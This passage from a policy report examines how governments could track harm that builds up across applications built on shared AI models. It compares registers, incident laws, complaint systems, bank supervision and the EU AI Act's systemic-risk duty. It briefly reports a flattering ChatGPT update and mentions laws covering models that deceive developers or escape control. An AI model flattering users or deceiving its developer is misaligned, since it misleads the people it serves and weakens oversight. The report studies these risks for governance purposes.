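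China's registration system comes closer to connecting applications with models. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since 2023, public generative AI services that could have such influence have needed a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an application calls a model that has already completed this process, its operator can register with a local office instead, and must tell users the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications, and both numbers have grown since. The public lists don't include the number of users or describe any harm, and companies don't have to file tools that only their own staff use. The government also uses the system to control the services' political content, which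 limits its value as an example for safety regulation elsewhere.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state. Neither law requires developers to list the applications built on their models.

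The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 excludes most aggregate harm. It covers injuries that result from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fictional model's 365,000 harms a year would not trigger a report in California if each was a separate event, however serious they were together. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely.

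| System | Records which model an application uses? | Records how much people use it? | Records harms below a single serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | No field for it | No, though it lists some public bodies that use a system | No |
| China's algorithm register | Lists the company's algorithm, not a general-purpose model beneath it | No | No |
| China's generative AI filings | Yes, for registered applications that call a filed model | No | No |
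| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |

Other kinds of regulation show that more detailed records are possible. EU banks, for example, must keep registers of their technology suppliers.

### Tracing a fault to the applications that inherit it

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) tried to do by hand what a good register would do automatically. They began with PLIP, a model that interprets images of diseased tissue. Its developers trained it partly on images from LAION-5B, a huge public dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. PLIP's developers used only 32,000 images from the dataset, and nobody has shown that these included any of the illegal ones. They also used posts from Twitter, which has since changed its rules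 on how people may use them.

Wang and colleagues looked for other medical models that had inherited these problems. They spent more than 60 hours reading papers and technical reports, at least two hours for each model, and found four models that relied on PLIP. At two hours each, tracing the fictional model's 5,000 applications would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and many of those applications would have no paper to read.

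Wang and colleagues propose a machine-readable record for each model that lists the models and datasets it came from. A new model's record would inherit most of its contents from the record of the model it was built on. When someone found a fault, software could follow the links between records and warn everyone downstream, much as programmers already receive warnings about faulty code libraries. Companies could keep their own records private and still connect them to the public ones.

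Wang and colleagues had published just over 50 records, covering a tiny fraction of downloadable models. They designed the system mainly for open models and did not intend it to make companies disclose how they trained closed ones. But the most useful link for a closed model is simply which application calls which version, and the provider or cloud host already has part of that information in its billing records.

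### Turning complaints into evidence

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the public a place to report problems with a particular AI system. People affected by the system describe their own experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and particular patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the AI company, an organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a government agency.

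Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so analysts can count the stories but can't learn much about how any one model behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI.

Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why combining reports is important. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data. Health officials, by contrast, monitor the US vaccine-reporting system, VAERS, specifically for unusual patterns. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger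 men. The contrast between the two systems may be less stark than Dai and colleagues suggest, because the bureau has said that complaints help it decide what to investigate.

Users went through an improvised version of this process with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, pooling their reports on social media. Dai and colleagues think this worked partly by luck. Flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots, while reports of a fault that harms a small group in a less entertaining way would spread much less. They contrast the update with accounts on Reddit of people who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable public response at the time.

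If people reported 6% of the fictional model's harms, the median share found in drug studies, each deployer would receive about four reports a year, while a central administrator would receive about 60 a day. The administrator could then notice a sudden change, but probably only in harms that people recognise, unlike the false claims in the persuasion experiments. It would also need a way to deal with companies or campaigners who flooded it with false reports.

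An AI company that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore embarrassing results. An outside administrator can apply public or legal pressure but may know only what people reported. An independent system would therefore work best if the company also had to disclose when it updated the model and how much people used it.

### The numbers governments could ask for

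Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask model hosts for total usage and usage by sector and region, and ask deployers what people use their applications for. They also list refused requests, closed accounts and minutes of downtime each month. Governments could begin by collecting public reports of harm and requesting data voluntarily. But companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't, so Stein and colleagues expect that governments may need to require safety-critical information by law. They cite a British law that lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys.

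Data on usage by sector would make it possible to convert counts of incident reports into rates. For example, a model with 20 reports of bad medical advice in 3 million medical conversations would have five times the report rate of a model with 40 reports in 30 million. This comparison would still assume that the two models' users were equally likely to report a problem.

Companies object that these numbers are commercially sensitive. Stein and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback, but note that with drugs and pesticides, promises of full confidentiality have put commercial interests in conflict with public safety. A government could collect the detailed figures in confidence and publish only broad ranges. Misuse statistics are harder to handle, because publishing them could help attackers, and requiring companies to publish their own counts gives them a reason not to look very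 hard for misuse.

Monitoring also needs funding. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, while independent monitors need both money and access. Asking a few large hosts for a monthly total would be cheap. A network like Sentinel costs much more because every participant has to convert its records to the same format and keep them up to date.

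Hospitals may be the best place to try such a network for AI. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to see a trend. When the hospital combines the errors from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, so it can shorten the input for each task.

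Kellogg and colleagues would extend the idea to many hospitals that use the same model. The hospitals wouldn't have to share patient data or models, but they would need to record their use of AI in the same way. Such records could also help link patients' exposure to a model with their outcomes. To take an invented example, a hospital that logs which model drafted a patient's discharge instructions already has a record of whether that patient came back. The method would leave out anyone who asked a chatbot for medical advice at home.

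### Registers that nobody updates or reads

Critics of registers argue that they soon go out of date. Deployers can switch models by changing a line of code. If each deployer switches at random times, twice a year on average, and updates its entry once a year, fewer than half of the entries will be correct at any given time. Entries for applications that choose among several models for each request would be wrong even more often. A register that drew on hosts' billing records could stay current without manual updates, but it would miss models that people run on their own machines.

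Some registers stay nearly empty. The British government said in February 2024 that its departments would have to publish records of the algorithms they used, but by November its public register contained only nine records. Governments can fine companies that fail to register, but they tend to be less strict with their own departments.

Regulators can also fail to act on good data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records of flights around the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, it found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and within 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and within 200 feet vertically. The FAA had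 this data before the crash but had not acted on the pattern, even though the United States has a widely admired system for sharing aviation data.

A regulator can guard against this by deciding in advance which results require a response. It might, for example, make a provider investigate whenever the reporting ratio for one of its models passed 2. Such a rule would produce false alarms. If the regulator tracked 50 kinds of harm in each of 20 models and used a test with a 5% error rate, it could expect about 50 false alarms in every round even if no model had a problem. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the small, widespread harms the system was meant to find. The regulator would therefore need enough staff to investigate many alarms, most of them false.

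## What bank supervision teaches about risks no single bank can see

Bank supervisors had large staffs and wide legal powers before the financial crisis of 2007–08, but they mostly examined banks one at a time and missed how banks could cause one another to fail. They have since built tools for monitoring the whole system. Those tools are the most developed precedent for overseeing AI models that thousands of companies share.

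### Ten prudent banks

The fallacy of composition is assuming that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. In banking, the standard example is the fire sale. *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) models fire sales by assuming that a bank that suffers a loss sells assets to bring its debt back into proportion, that it sells some of everything it owns, and that an asset's price falls further the more of it banks sell.

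Suppose ten banks each own £100 billion of the same bonds. Each bought them with £90 billion of borrowed money and £10 billion of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Each wants to hold no more than £10 of assets for every £1 of equity. The market for the bonds is thin, so every £10 billion of sales lowers their price by 0.2%.

Bad news now lowers the bond price by 1%, leaving each bank with £99 billion of bonds and £9 billion of equity, or £11 of assets per £1 of equity. To return to £10 of assets per £1, each bank has to sell £9 billion of bonds and use the proceeds to repay debt. The table shows the result if the banks sell before the price moves again, which is a generous assumption.

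| Each selling bank's position | After the bad news | If one bank sells | If all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | £99.0 billion | £89.8 billion | £88.4 billion |
| Equity | £9.0 billion | £8.8 billion | £7.4 billion |
| Assets per £1 of equity | £11.00 | £10.16 | £11.98 |

A bank that sells alone becomes safer, but when all ten sell, each ends up further from its target than before. Each loses £1.6 billion from the sales, on top of the £1 billion it lost to the bad news. If the banks try again, each sells another £14.6 billion of bonds and loses a further £2.2 billion. By then, a 1% fall in the price has led to losses of almost half their equity.

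Each bank has acted reasonably given its own interests. If one bank sells alone, it loses about £160 million on the bonds it keeps and the other nine lose £1.6 billion between them, so the seller bears only about a tenth of the total loss. A supervisor who checked each bank separately would probably approve of the sale.

Greenwood and colleagues distinguish a bank's vulnerability from the harm it spreads to others. A small bank with a lot of debt may be very vulnerable to other banks' sales, but its own sales hardly move prices. The harm a bank spreads depends on its size, its debt ratio, its exposure to the shock, and its holdings of illiquid assets that other banks also own, all multiplied together. In their model of European banks during the debt crisis of 2010–11, merging the most exposed banks barely reduced the danger, but modest injections of equity into the banks that spread the most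 harm could have cut it by more than half.

These calculations require data on every bank's holdings. Duarte and Eisenbach (2015) extended the method to the United States using banks' regulatory filings and data from the market where securities dealers borrow against their assets.

### Supervising banks and supervising the system

The distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision owes much to *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), a speech by the head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Crockett defined the microprudential aim as making individual institutions less likely to fail, and the macroprudential aim as limiting what financial distress costs the economy.

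Crockett criticised the idea that the financial system is stable as long as every bank is sound. Trying to save every bank is excessive, since an occasional failure does little harm and teaches investors to be careful. It may also achieve too little, because banks can hurt one another by trying to stay sound. A bank that lends less in a recession protects itself, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more of the banks' existing borrowers default.

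Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, turned the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision into a method for setting banks' requirements. A microprudential supervisor sets each bank's requirements according to its own risk and accepts whatever total risk results. A macroprudential supervisor starts with the largest loss the whole system should be allowed to suffer, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much it adds to that loss. If two banks are equally likely to fail, but one tends to fail when all the others do, a microprudential supervisor treats them alike, while a macroprudential supervisor is stricter with that bank.

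Safety cases for individual AI applications also work from the bottom up. Each deployer shows that the risk from its own application is acceptable, and the total risk is whatever those risks add up to.

A supervisor also needs to know how risks are distributed and how institutions might affect one another. According to BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004), most of the indicators available in the early 2000s were bank-level figures added together, which showed neither. In the fire-sale example, the banks' combined balance sheet would be the same if each bank held a different kind of bond, but one bank's sales would then not hurt the others. Similarly, a model provider's count of total conversations doesn't show which applications would fail together or which hospitals have no alternative.

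### Banks that looked sound in 2008

In *Capital Discipline*, Haldane (2011) compared the capital ratios that 33 large international banks reported before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The banks that later needed government capital or guarantees had reported slightly stronger ratios than the others. An alarm set to go off when a bank's main ratio fell below 8% would have wrongly flagged half of the safe banks and missed 43% of those that got into trouble. Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, likened this to tossing a coin.

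The ratios were a poor guide even to individual banks, so they aren't clean evidence that sound banks can make an unsound system. A large bank might need 200 million calculations to produce one ratio. When British regulators gave several banks the same imaginary portfolio, the capital that banks thought they needed for its company loans differed by around 150%. Share prices were a better warning. The stock-market value of the troubled banks, relative to their assets, began falling in April 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed.

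*The Turner Review*, the 2009 account of the financial crisis by Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), found that some well-run banks suffered from developments they couldn't influence, while at many others the boards had failed to restrain excessive risks. The FSA called its concentration on individual institutions a failing common to bank supervisors around the world. More inspectors would not necessarily have helped. One American agency kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, yet the American system had been no better at preventing failures than the British one.

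*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009) points out that highly regulated banks were central to the financial crisis. It concludes that supervisors needed different rules more than they needed to apply the old ones to more firms.

Banks had packaged home loans into complicated securities and sold them to one another, but in 2008 nobody, including supervisors, had an overview of the total (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability*). Even a supervisor with access to every file would have needed to know to add up those particular loans.

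### Four tools for the whole system

In an ordinary stress test, each bank works out what it would lose in an imaginary recession. A system-wide test also asks how each firm would react, then checks whether the reactions are compatible. The Bank of England ran one in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors. Participants described what they would sell or borrow after a sudden market shock, and the Bank used their combined answers to revise the scenario for a second round. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Each plan was reasonable by itself, and the conflict showed up only when the Bank compared them.

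The countercyclical buffer is extra equity that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Crockett had argued for something like it, because ordinary measures of risk look best near the top of a boom, when the danger is greatest. Under the international rules known as Basel III, supervisors consult the gap between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and the long-run trend of that ratio. The guide for setting the buffer, when the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, is

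buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The percentage applies to risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. The formula suggests a buffer of 1.25% for a gap of 6 points, but supervisors can depart from it. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

Surcharges require the most important banks to hold extra equity at all times, usually 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. International regulators score each bank on its size, complexity, links to other banks and business abroad, and on how hard it would be to replace. Most of the scores are shares of a worldwide total, so a bank can't work out its own score until somebody has collected figures from all the others.

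ΔCoVaR, which Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, proposed, estimates how much worse the system's bad weeks are when a particular bank is in distress:

ΔCoVaR = system's tail loss when the bank is in distress − system's tail loss when the bank is in its normal state

For example, when a bank is having a normal week, the system might lose more than £20 billion only 5% of the time. When the same bank is at the edge of its own worst 5% of weeks, that threshold might rise to £50 billion. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then £30 billion. The bank doesn't necessarily cause that increase, because a fall in house prices could hurt both the bank and the system.

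Researchers can estimate ΔCoVaR from public share prices, whereas the other three tools largely depend on confidential data. But with 5% thresholds, distress combined with a tail loss happens by definition in only one week out of 400, or about once in eight years, so the estimates rely heavily on statistical assumptions.

### Records that only an authority can demand

The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 showed why regulators want to see positions across a whole market. Archegos had made large bets on a few shares through contracts with several banks. Each bank knew only about its own contracts, and Archegos had misled the banks about the full size of its positions. When the shares fell, the banks rushed to sell, and together they lost more than $10 billion. A similar problem arises when someone splits misuse between several AI providers, because no provider has the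 others' records.

Trade repositories are central databases meant to close this kind of gap. In the EU, both parties to a derivatives contract have had to report it to a repository since 2014, so authorities can add up a firm's positions across all its banks. American reporting rules didn't cover the kind of contract Archegos used until November 2021, eight months after the firm collapsed. Danielsson and Uthemann note that supervisors still keep much of their data in separate collections that they don't fully share, even between departments of one central bank.

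The EU has also begun recording which technology suppliers the financial system depends on. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers must keep a register of its contracts with these suppliers. For each contract, the register lists the service and the business function it supports. If the function is critical, the register also lists important subcontractors and how easily the firm could replace the supplier. National authorities pass the registers to three EU agencies, which combine them to look for suppliers that many firms share.

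In November 2025, the agencies used the registers to designate 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The agencies can now demand information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can make financial firms stop using that supplier as a last resort. None of the 19 was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

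DORA's registers record suppliers, but not necessarily the models behind their services. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may list only Amazon if the function isn't critical. The standard list of service types has no category for AI models, so an authority looking for every bank that depends on one version of a model would still have to ask the banks. Even so, the registers come closer to showing shared dependence than anything that exists for schools, recruiters or most hospitals.

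Britain has a similar scheme, under which the Treasury can designate critical third parties. It came into force in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any company, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud providers.

### AI as a shared supplier to finance

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, warned in 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this and lacked comparable data. It suggested tracking how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could switch suppliers.

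The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that if many firms relied on the same model or data, a weakness in it could lead them all to misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the same kinds of borrower. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, three suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model providers, up from 18% two years earlier. These percentages don't show how much any firm used a model or what would happen if it failed.

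A supervisor that analyses the financial system with the same AI as the banks may miss the same risks. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that it may then notice a problem only once a crisis has begun. They recommend running several AI systems from different vendors, trained on different data. The leaderboard studies showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so this would give an authority less independence than the number of vendors suggests.

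Concentration may also have an advantage. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warned that an economy built on one or a few models would be vulnerable to those models' faults, but added that a company with little competition is under less pressure to rush out an unsafe model.

An attempt to measure the danger in financial markets comes from Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They estimate that investors' use of similar AI systems makes extreme market losses 18% to 54% larger. In their model, the losses grow by a factor of

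M = 1 / (1 − r)

where r rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of the signals they receive, and the degree to which AI predictions affect what they predict. The estimates of r run from 0.15 to 0.35. But Meng and Chen infer that about 70% of institutions use AI from how alike their share portfolios have become, and portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds. They also acknowledge that they haven't established cause and effect for the feedback from predictions.

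### Bank-style rules for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal presented in July, translates six parts of Basel III into rules for AI companies. Developers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a central coordinator, which would watch for problems shared by several companies, such as a way of getting round safeguards that works on two companies' models. The riskiest models would need more testing and tighter controls, much as riskier loans require more capital.

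Mehta's measure of exposure is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. If two models have the same compute and autonomy, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other 0.01, the first scores 50 times as high. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero, so Mehta adds a minimum value of R for the most capable models.

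Because R is scaled to the current leader, it would stay the same for every model if they all reached twice as many people next year. The leader's R is always 1, however many applications adopt it. ECAR can therefore help rank models at one moment, but it can miss growth in the total number of people exposed. It also doesn't estimate how likely a model is to be faulty, only how much a faulty model could affect.

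Mehta restricts the scheme to models that AI companies use internally, arguing that these are often the most capable versions and that existing law mostly applies to released products. External products would come in a later phase, so the first version would leave out the thousands of applications where accumulated harm arises. The proposal includes no experiments, and Mehta presents the measures as starting points for a voluntary trial.

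Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve staff members, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026) that monitoring cannot remove the risk of depending on one model, and that authorities would have to limit that dependence beforehand. The paper gives only their own views.

The argument concerns irreversible harm from AI agents. If catastrophic faults arrive at a steady rate h per year, the chance of at least one within T years is

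1 − e^(−hT)

If faults occur at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.5%. If a fault does its damage before any monitor can respond, only a lower rate of faults can reduce that chance, however good the monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee prove results of this kind in several mathematical settings, using illustrative numbers throughout.

The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can step in. If monitoring stopped half of the faults in time, the ten-year risk would fall to 4.9%. The assumption fits an agent that sends an irreversible payment or deletes the only copy of a record, but many harms from a shared model build up over days or months. OpenAI withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update within days, which limited the harm even though monitoring had not prevented it. The theorem is no reason to abandon monitoring for slow harms like that.

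Nagaraj and Lee also find that companies left to themselves spend too little on prevention. As in the fire sale, each company pays the whole cost of its precautions while others receive part of the benefit.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank losses are measured in money, so a supervisor can add a loss on mortgages to a loss on bonds and compare the sum with a bank's equity. The harms from AI applications have no accepted common unit that would let a regulator add a worsened delusion to a frozen bank account or a changed vote. Health economists compare different illnesses by the years of healthy life lost to them, which might work for medical errors but hardly for political influence. A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but it would then not have the single total that Borio's method starts from.

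Bank records are also easier to check than a model provider's. One bank's loan is another's debt, so an error in either bank's records should show up as a mismatch. A provider's traffic figures could similarly be checked against cloud bills and deployers' logs, but there is no second record for its count of harmful conversations. Mehta adds that investors continually reprice banks, while no market does this for an AI company's safety.

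Equity protects depositors by covering a bank's losses. A bank with £10 billion of equity can lose £9 billion and still repay its depositors in full. An AI company can pay compensation, but safety testing doesn't make up for an injury the way equity covers a bad loan. Nagaraj and Lee likewise find no analogue of capital for AI agents, and propose that companies calculate how much containment they need.

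In a panic, a central bank can act as lender of last resort, accepting good assets as collateral so that banks don't have to sell them in a hurry. The nearest equivalent for AI is to restore an earlier version of the model or switch to another provider, which may stop further harm but can't undo the harm already done. Switching off a shared model can also cause harm if hospitals and banks rely on it.

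The comparison with a fire sale also applies to AI models only in part. A fire sale is dangerous because each bank's response weakens the others. When a shared model gives bad advice, the applications usually fail together because of a common cause, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Switching providers during an outage is an exception. If the new provider has 20% spare capacity, it can absorb one deployer that adds 1% to its traffic, but 40 such deployers would overload it.

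The tools that depend least on money transfer best, as the table shows.

| Bank tool | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide stress test | Ask large deployers what they would do if a shared model failed, and compare their answers | No single authority covers every industry |
| Countercyclical buffer | Tighten safeguards when use or capability grows quickly | Nobody has shown which measure of growth predicts harm |
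| Surcharge for important banks | Require more testing of the most widely used models | It needs a figure for total use, including copies on private machines |
| ΔCoVaR | Compare harm across all applications when one model is faulty and when it is normal | It needs a continuous record of harm to play the part of share prices |
| Supplier register | Record the model beneath each application | Existing registers mostly list suppliers rather than models |

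A joint exercise is probably the easiest of these to try because it requires no agreed measure of harm. It could reveal, for example, that 40 deployers have the same backup plan before they all need to use it.

### A mixed record in banking

Macroprudential tools have not worked well enough for anyone to copy them with confidence. Haldane, writing soon after regulators agreed on Basel III, called the record of international capital standards mixed and doubted that the new version would be the last. Danielsson and Uthemann consider macroprudential policy much harder to carry out than rules for individual banks, less accurate, and more open to lobbying. Supervisors often learn only after a crisis which data they needed, and an authority that tried to watch everything would get a great many false alarms.

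The statistical measures have drawn particular criticism. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, tested CoVaR and a similar measure and found their signals highly unreliable. Loffler and Raupach show that such measures of a bank's contribution to systemic risk can fall after a change that makes the whole system riskier. A bank that managed its score could therefore do harm while appearing to improve. Adrian and Brunnermeier did find that CoVaR's value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of its value during the crisis, though this is a forecast of the measure itself rather than of which banks would fail.

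Lists of important institutions can also mislead regulators. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the international list of systemically important banks when it failed in March 2023, but the American government protected all its depositors because it feared a wider panic. Credit Suisse was on the list, had to hold extra capital as a result and reported capital well above its requirements, and the Swiss government still had to arrange its emergency sale to UBS that month. An AI regulator that watched only the largest providers could overlook a smaller model that most hospital software relied on.

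Stricter rules for banks also push some lending towards less regulated firms, just as tighter monitoring by AI providers can push misuse towards models that nobody monitors. Supporters of the reforms point out that banks came through the 2020 pandemic in good condition. But governments and central banks were supporting the whole economy at the time, so it is hard to say how much the new rules helped.

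Bank supervisors have few crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43. An AI regulator would likewise have few cases of a fault that disabled every application built on the model at once. It would learn much faster about harms that happen a thousand times a day, if it had access to records of them.

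## The EU duty to assess systemic risk from general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now demand records from developers of general-purpose models, much as a bank supervisor can from a bank. In finance, systemic risk means a threat to the whole system, but the Act has its own legal definition, which may or may not include harm that builds up across thousands of ordinary applications.

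Such a duty is rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer and found that only the EU legally obliged model developers to evaluate their models.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

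The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is the hardest to reconcile with aggregate risk. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures one in every 100,000 people who describe chest pain. A much weaker model could make the same mistake, so on a strict reading the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people it harms.

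Reach looks more promising, but the Act doesn't define it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from an EU collection of external studies on the Act, proposes counting the people who directly interact with a model. This would exclude someone whose CV the model ranked for an employer. Reach alone isn't enough either, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A widely used model that harmed nobody would affect the market without posing a systemic risk.

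The value chain is the series of companies between the model's developer and the people who use the finished products. A flaw that 5,000 applications inherit from one model spreads along this chain. The definition of systemic risk covers risks that "can" spread, so a provider would have to deal with a shared flaw even if it hadn't yet caused a failure.

### How a model comes under the duty

Under the current rules, given on the European Commission's page on *Article 51*, a model falls under the duty if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer can work out the number of operations before anyone has used the model.

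The Commission can also designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for these decisions. Five concern the model, including its size, its training data and its results in capability tests. The other two concern its users. One is the model's reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

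The fictional model with 5,000 applications would have only half the business users needed for that presumption, even if a separate European company ran each application. The criterion also gives the same weight to a company that sends one request a year as to one that sends a million a day. End users are harder to count, because people who use the model through another company's application usually register with that company. If the deployers added up their figures, someone who used five of the applications would count five times. These problems may seldom matter in practice, because a model popular enough to raise them would probably qualify through its training compute.

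### A duty about capabilities or about people

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a designated or automatically classified model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and protect it against theft and hacking. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including those from the model's use, so it can't meet the duty by showing that each application is safe enough on its own.

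People disagree about which risks the duty covers. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice favour a narrow reading. In a July 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they argue that the core of the definition is whether a risk is specific to frontier capabilities. They had drafted the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the compute threshold, and asked the Commission to say clearly that the duty applies only to frontier risks.

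The Act's preamble suggests a broader answer. According to the European Commission's page on *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. Its page on *Recital 111* treats high-impact capabilities and a significant impact due to reach as alternatives. The study of reach gives the example of a biased model, which can do widespread harm simply because many people use it, even if it is not at the frontier.

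A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the definition carries more weight. Under the narrow reading, though, if the Commission designated a popular but unremarkable model because of its impact, the provider would have to assess only the risks specific to capabilities its model lacks. That would leave the provider with almost nothing to do, so a court might prefer a reading that gives the designation some purpose.

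The duty probably depends on both a model's capabilities and its reach. Capabilities mostly determine which models it covers and which risks count, while reach affects how large those risks are. On this reading, the duty would cover a highly persuasive model that millions of people use, but it would be unclear whether it covers millions of small mistakes that any chatbot could make.

### Reach in the Code of Practice

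Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't sign it must find another adequate way to show the Commission that they comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) treats the three conditions in the Act's definition as essential characteristics of a systemic risk. Speed, irreversibility and growth with a model's reach are only "contributing" characteristics. The Code also lists the number of business users and end users as a possible source of risk, and explicitly includes people who use the model inside another product. A provider that considers only its own chatbot's users is therefore leaving some out.

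Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to an aggregate risk. The Code defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A propaganda campaign would clearly qualify. A slight, accidental bias in a chatbot's answers about an election could change as many votes, but it might not qualify because it is neither strategic nor targeted.

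For other harms, the provider has more discretion. It must consider a list of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination and democratic processes, then decide which are systemic for its model. If it concludes that users' growing dependence on a chatbot isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, it can leave that risk out of the rest of the assessment, though it must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

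A provider must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk it identifies, but it can do so in words such as "moderate". A verbal estimate may be honest when the evidence is poor, but nobody can add it to another provider's estimate or check it against later events.

The Code covers risks that grow without any change to the model. A provider must update its report to the AI Office if a material change in the model's use, or in the products that contain it, undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. For its most capable models, the provider must normally send an update at least every six months. If the fictional model gained 5,000 more applications, its provider might have to justify the risk again even though the model had not changed.

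### Monitoring in other companies' applications

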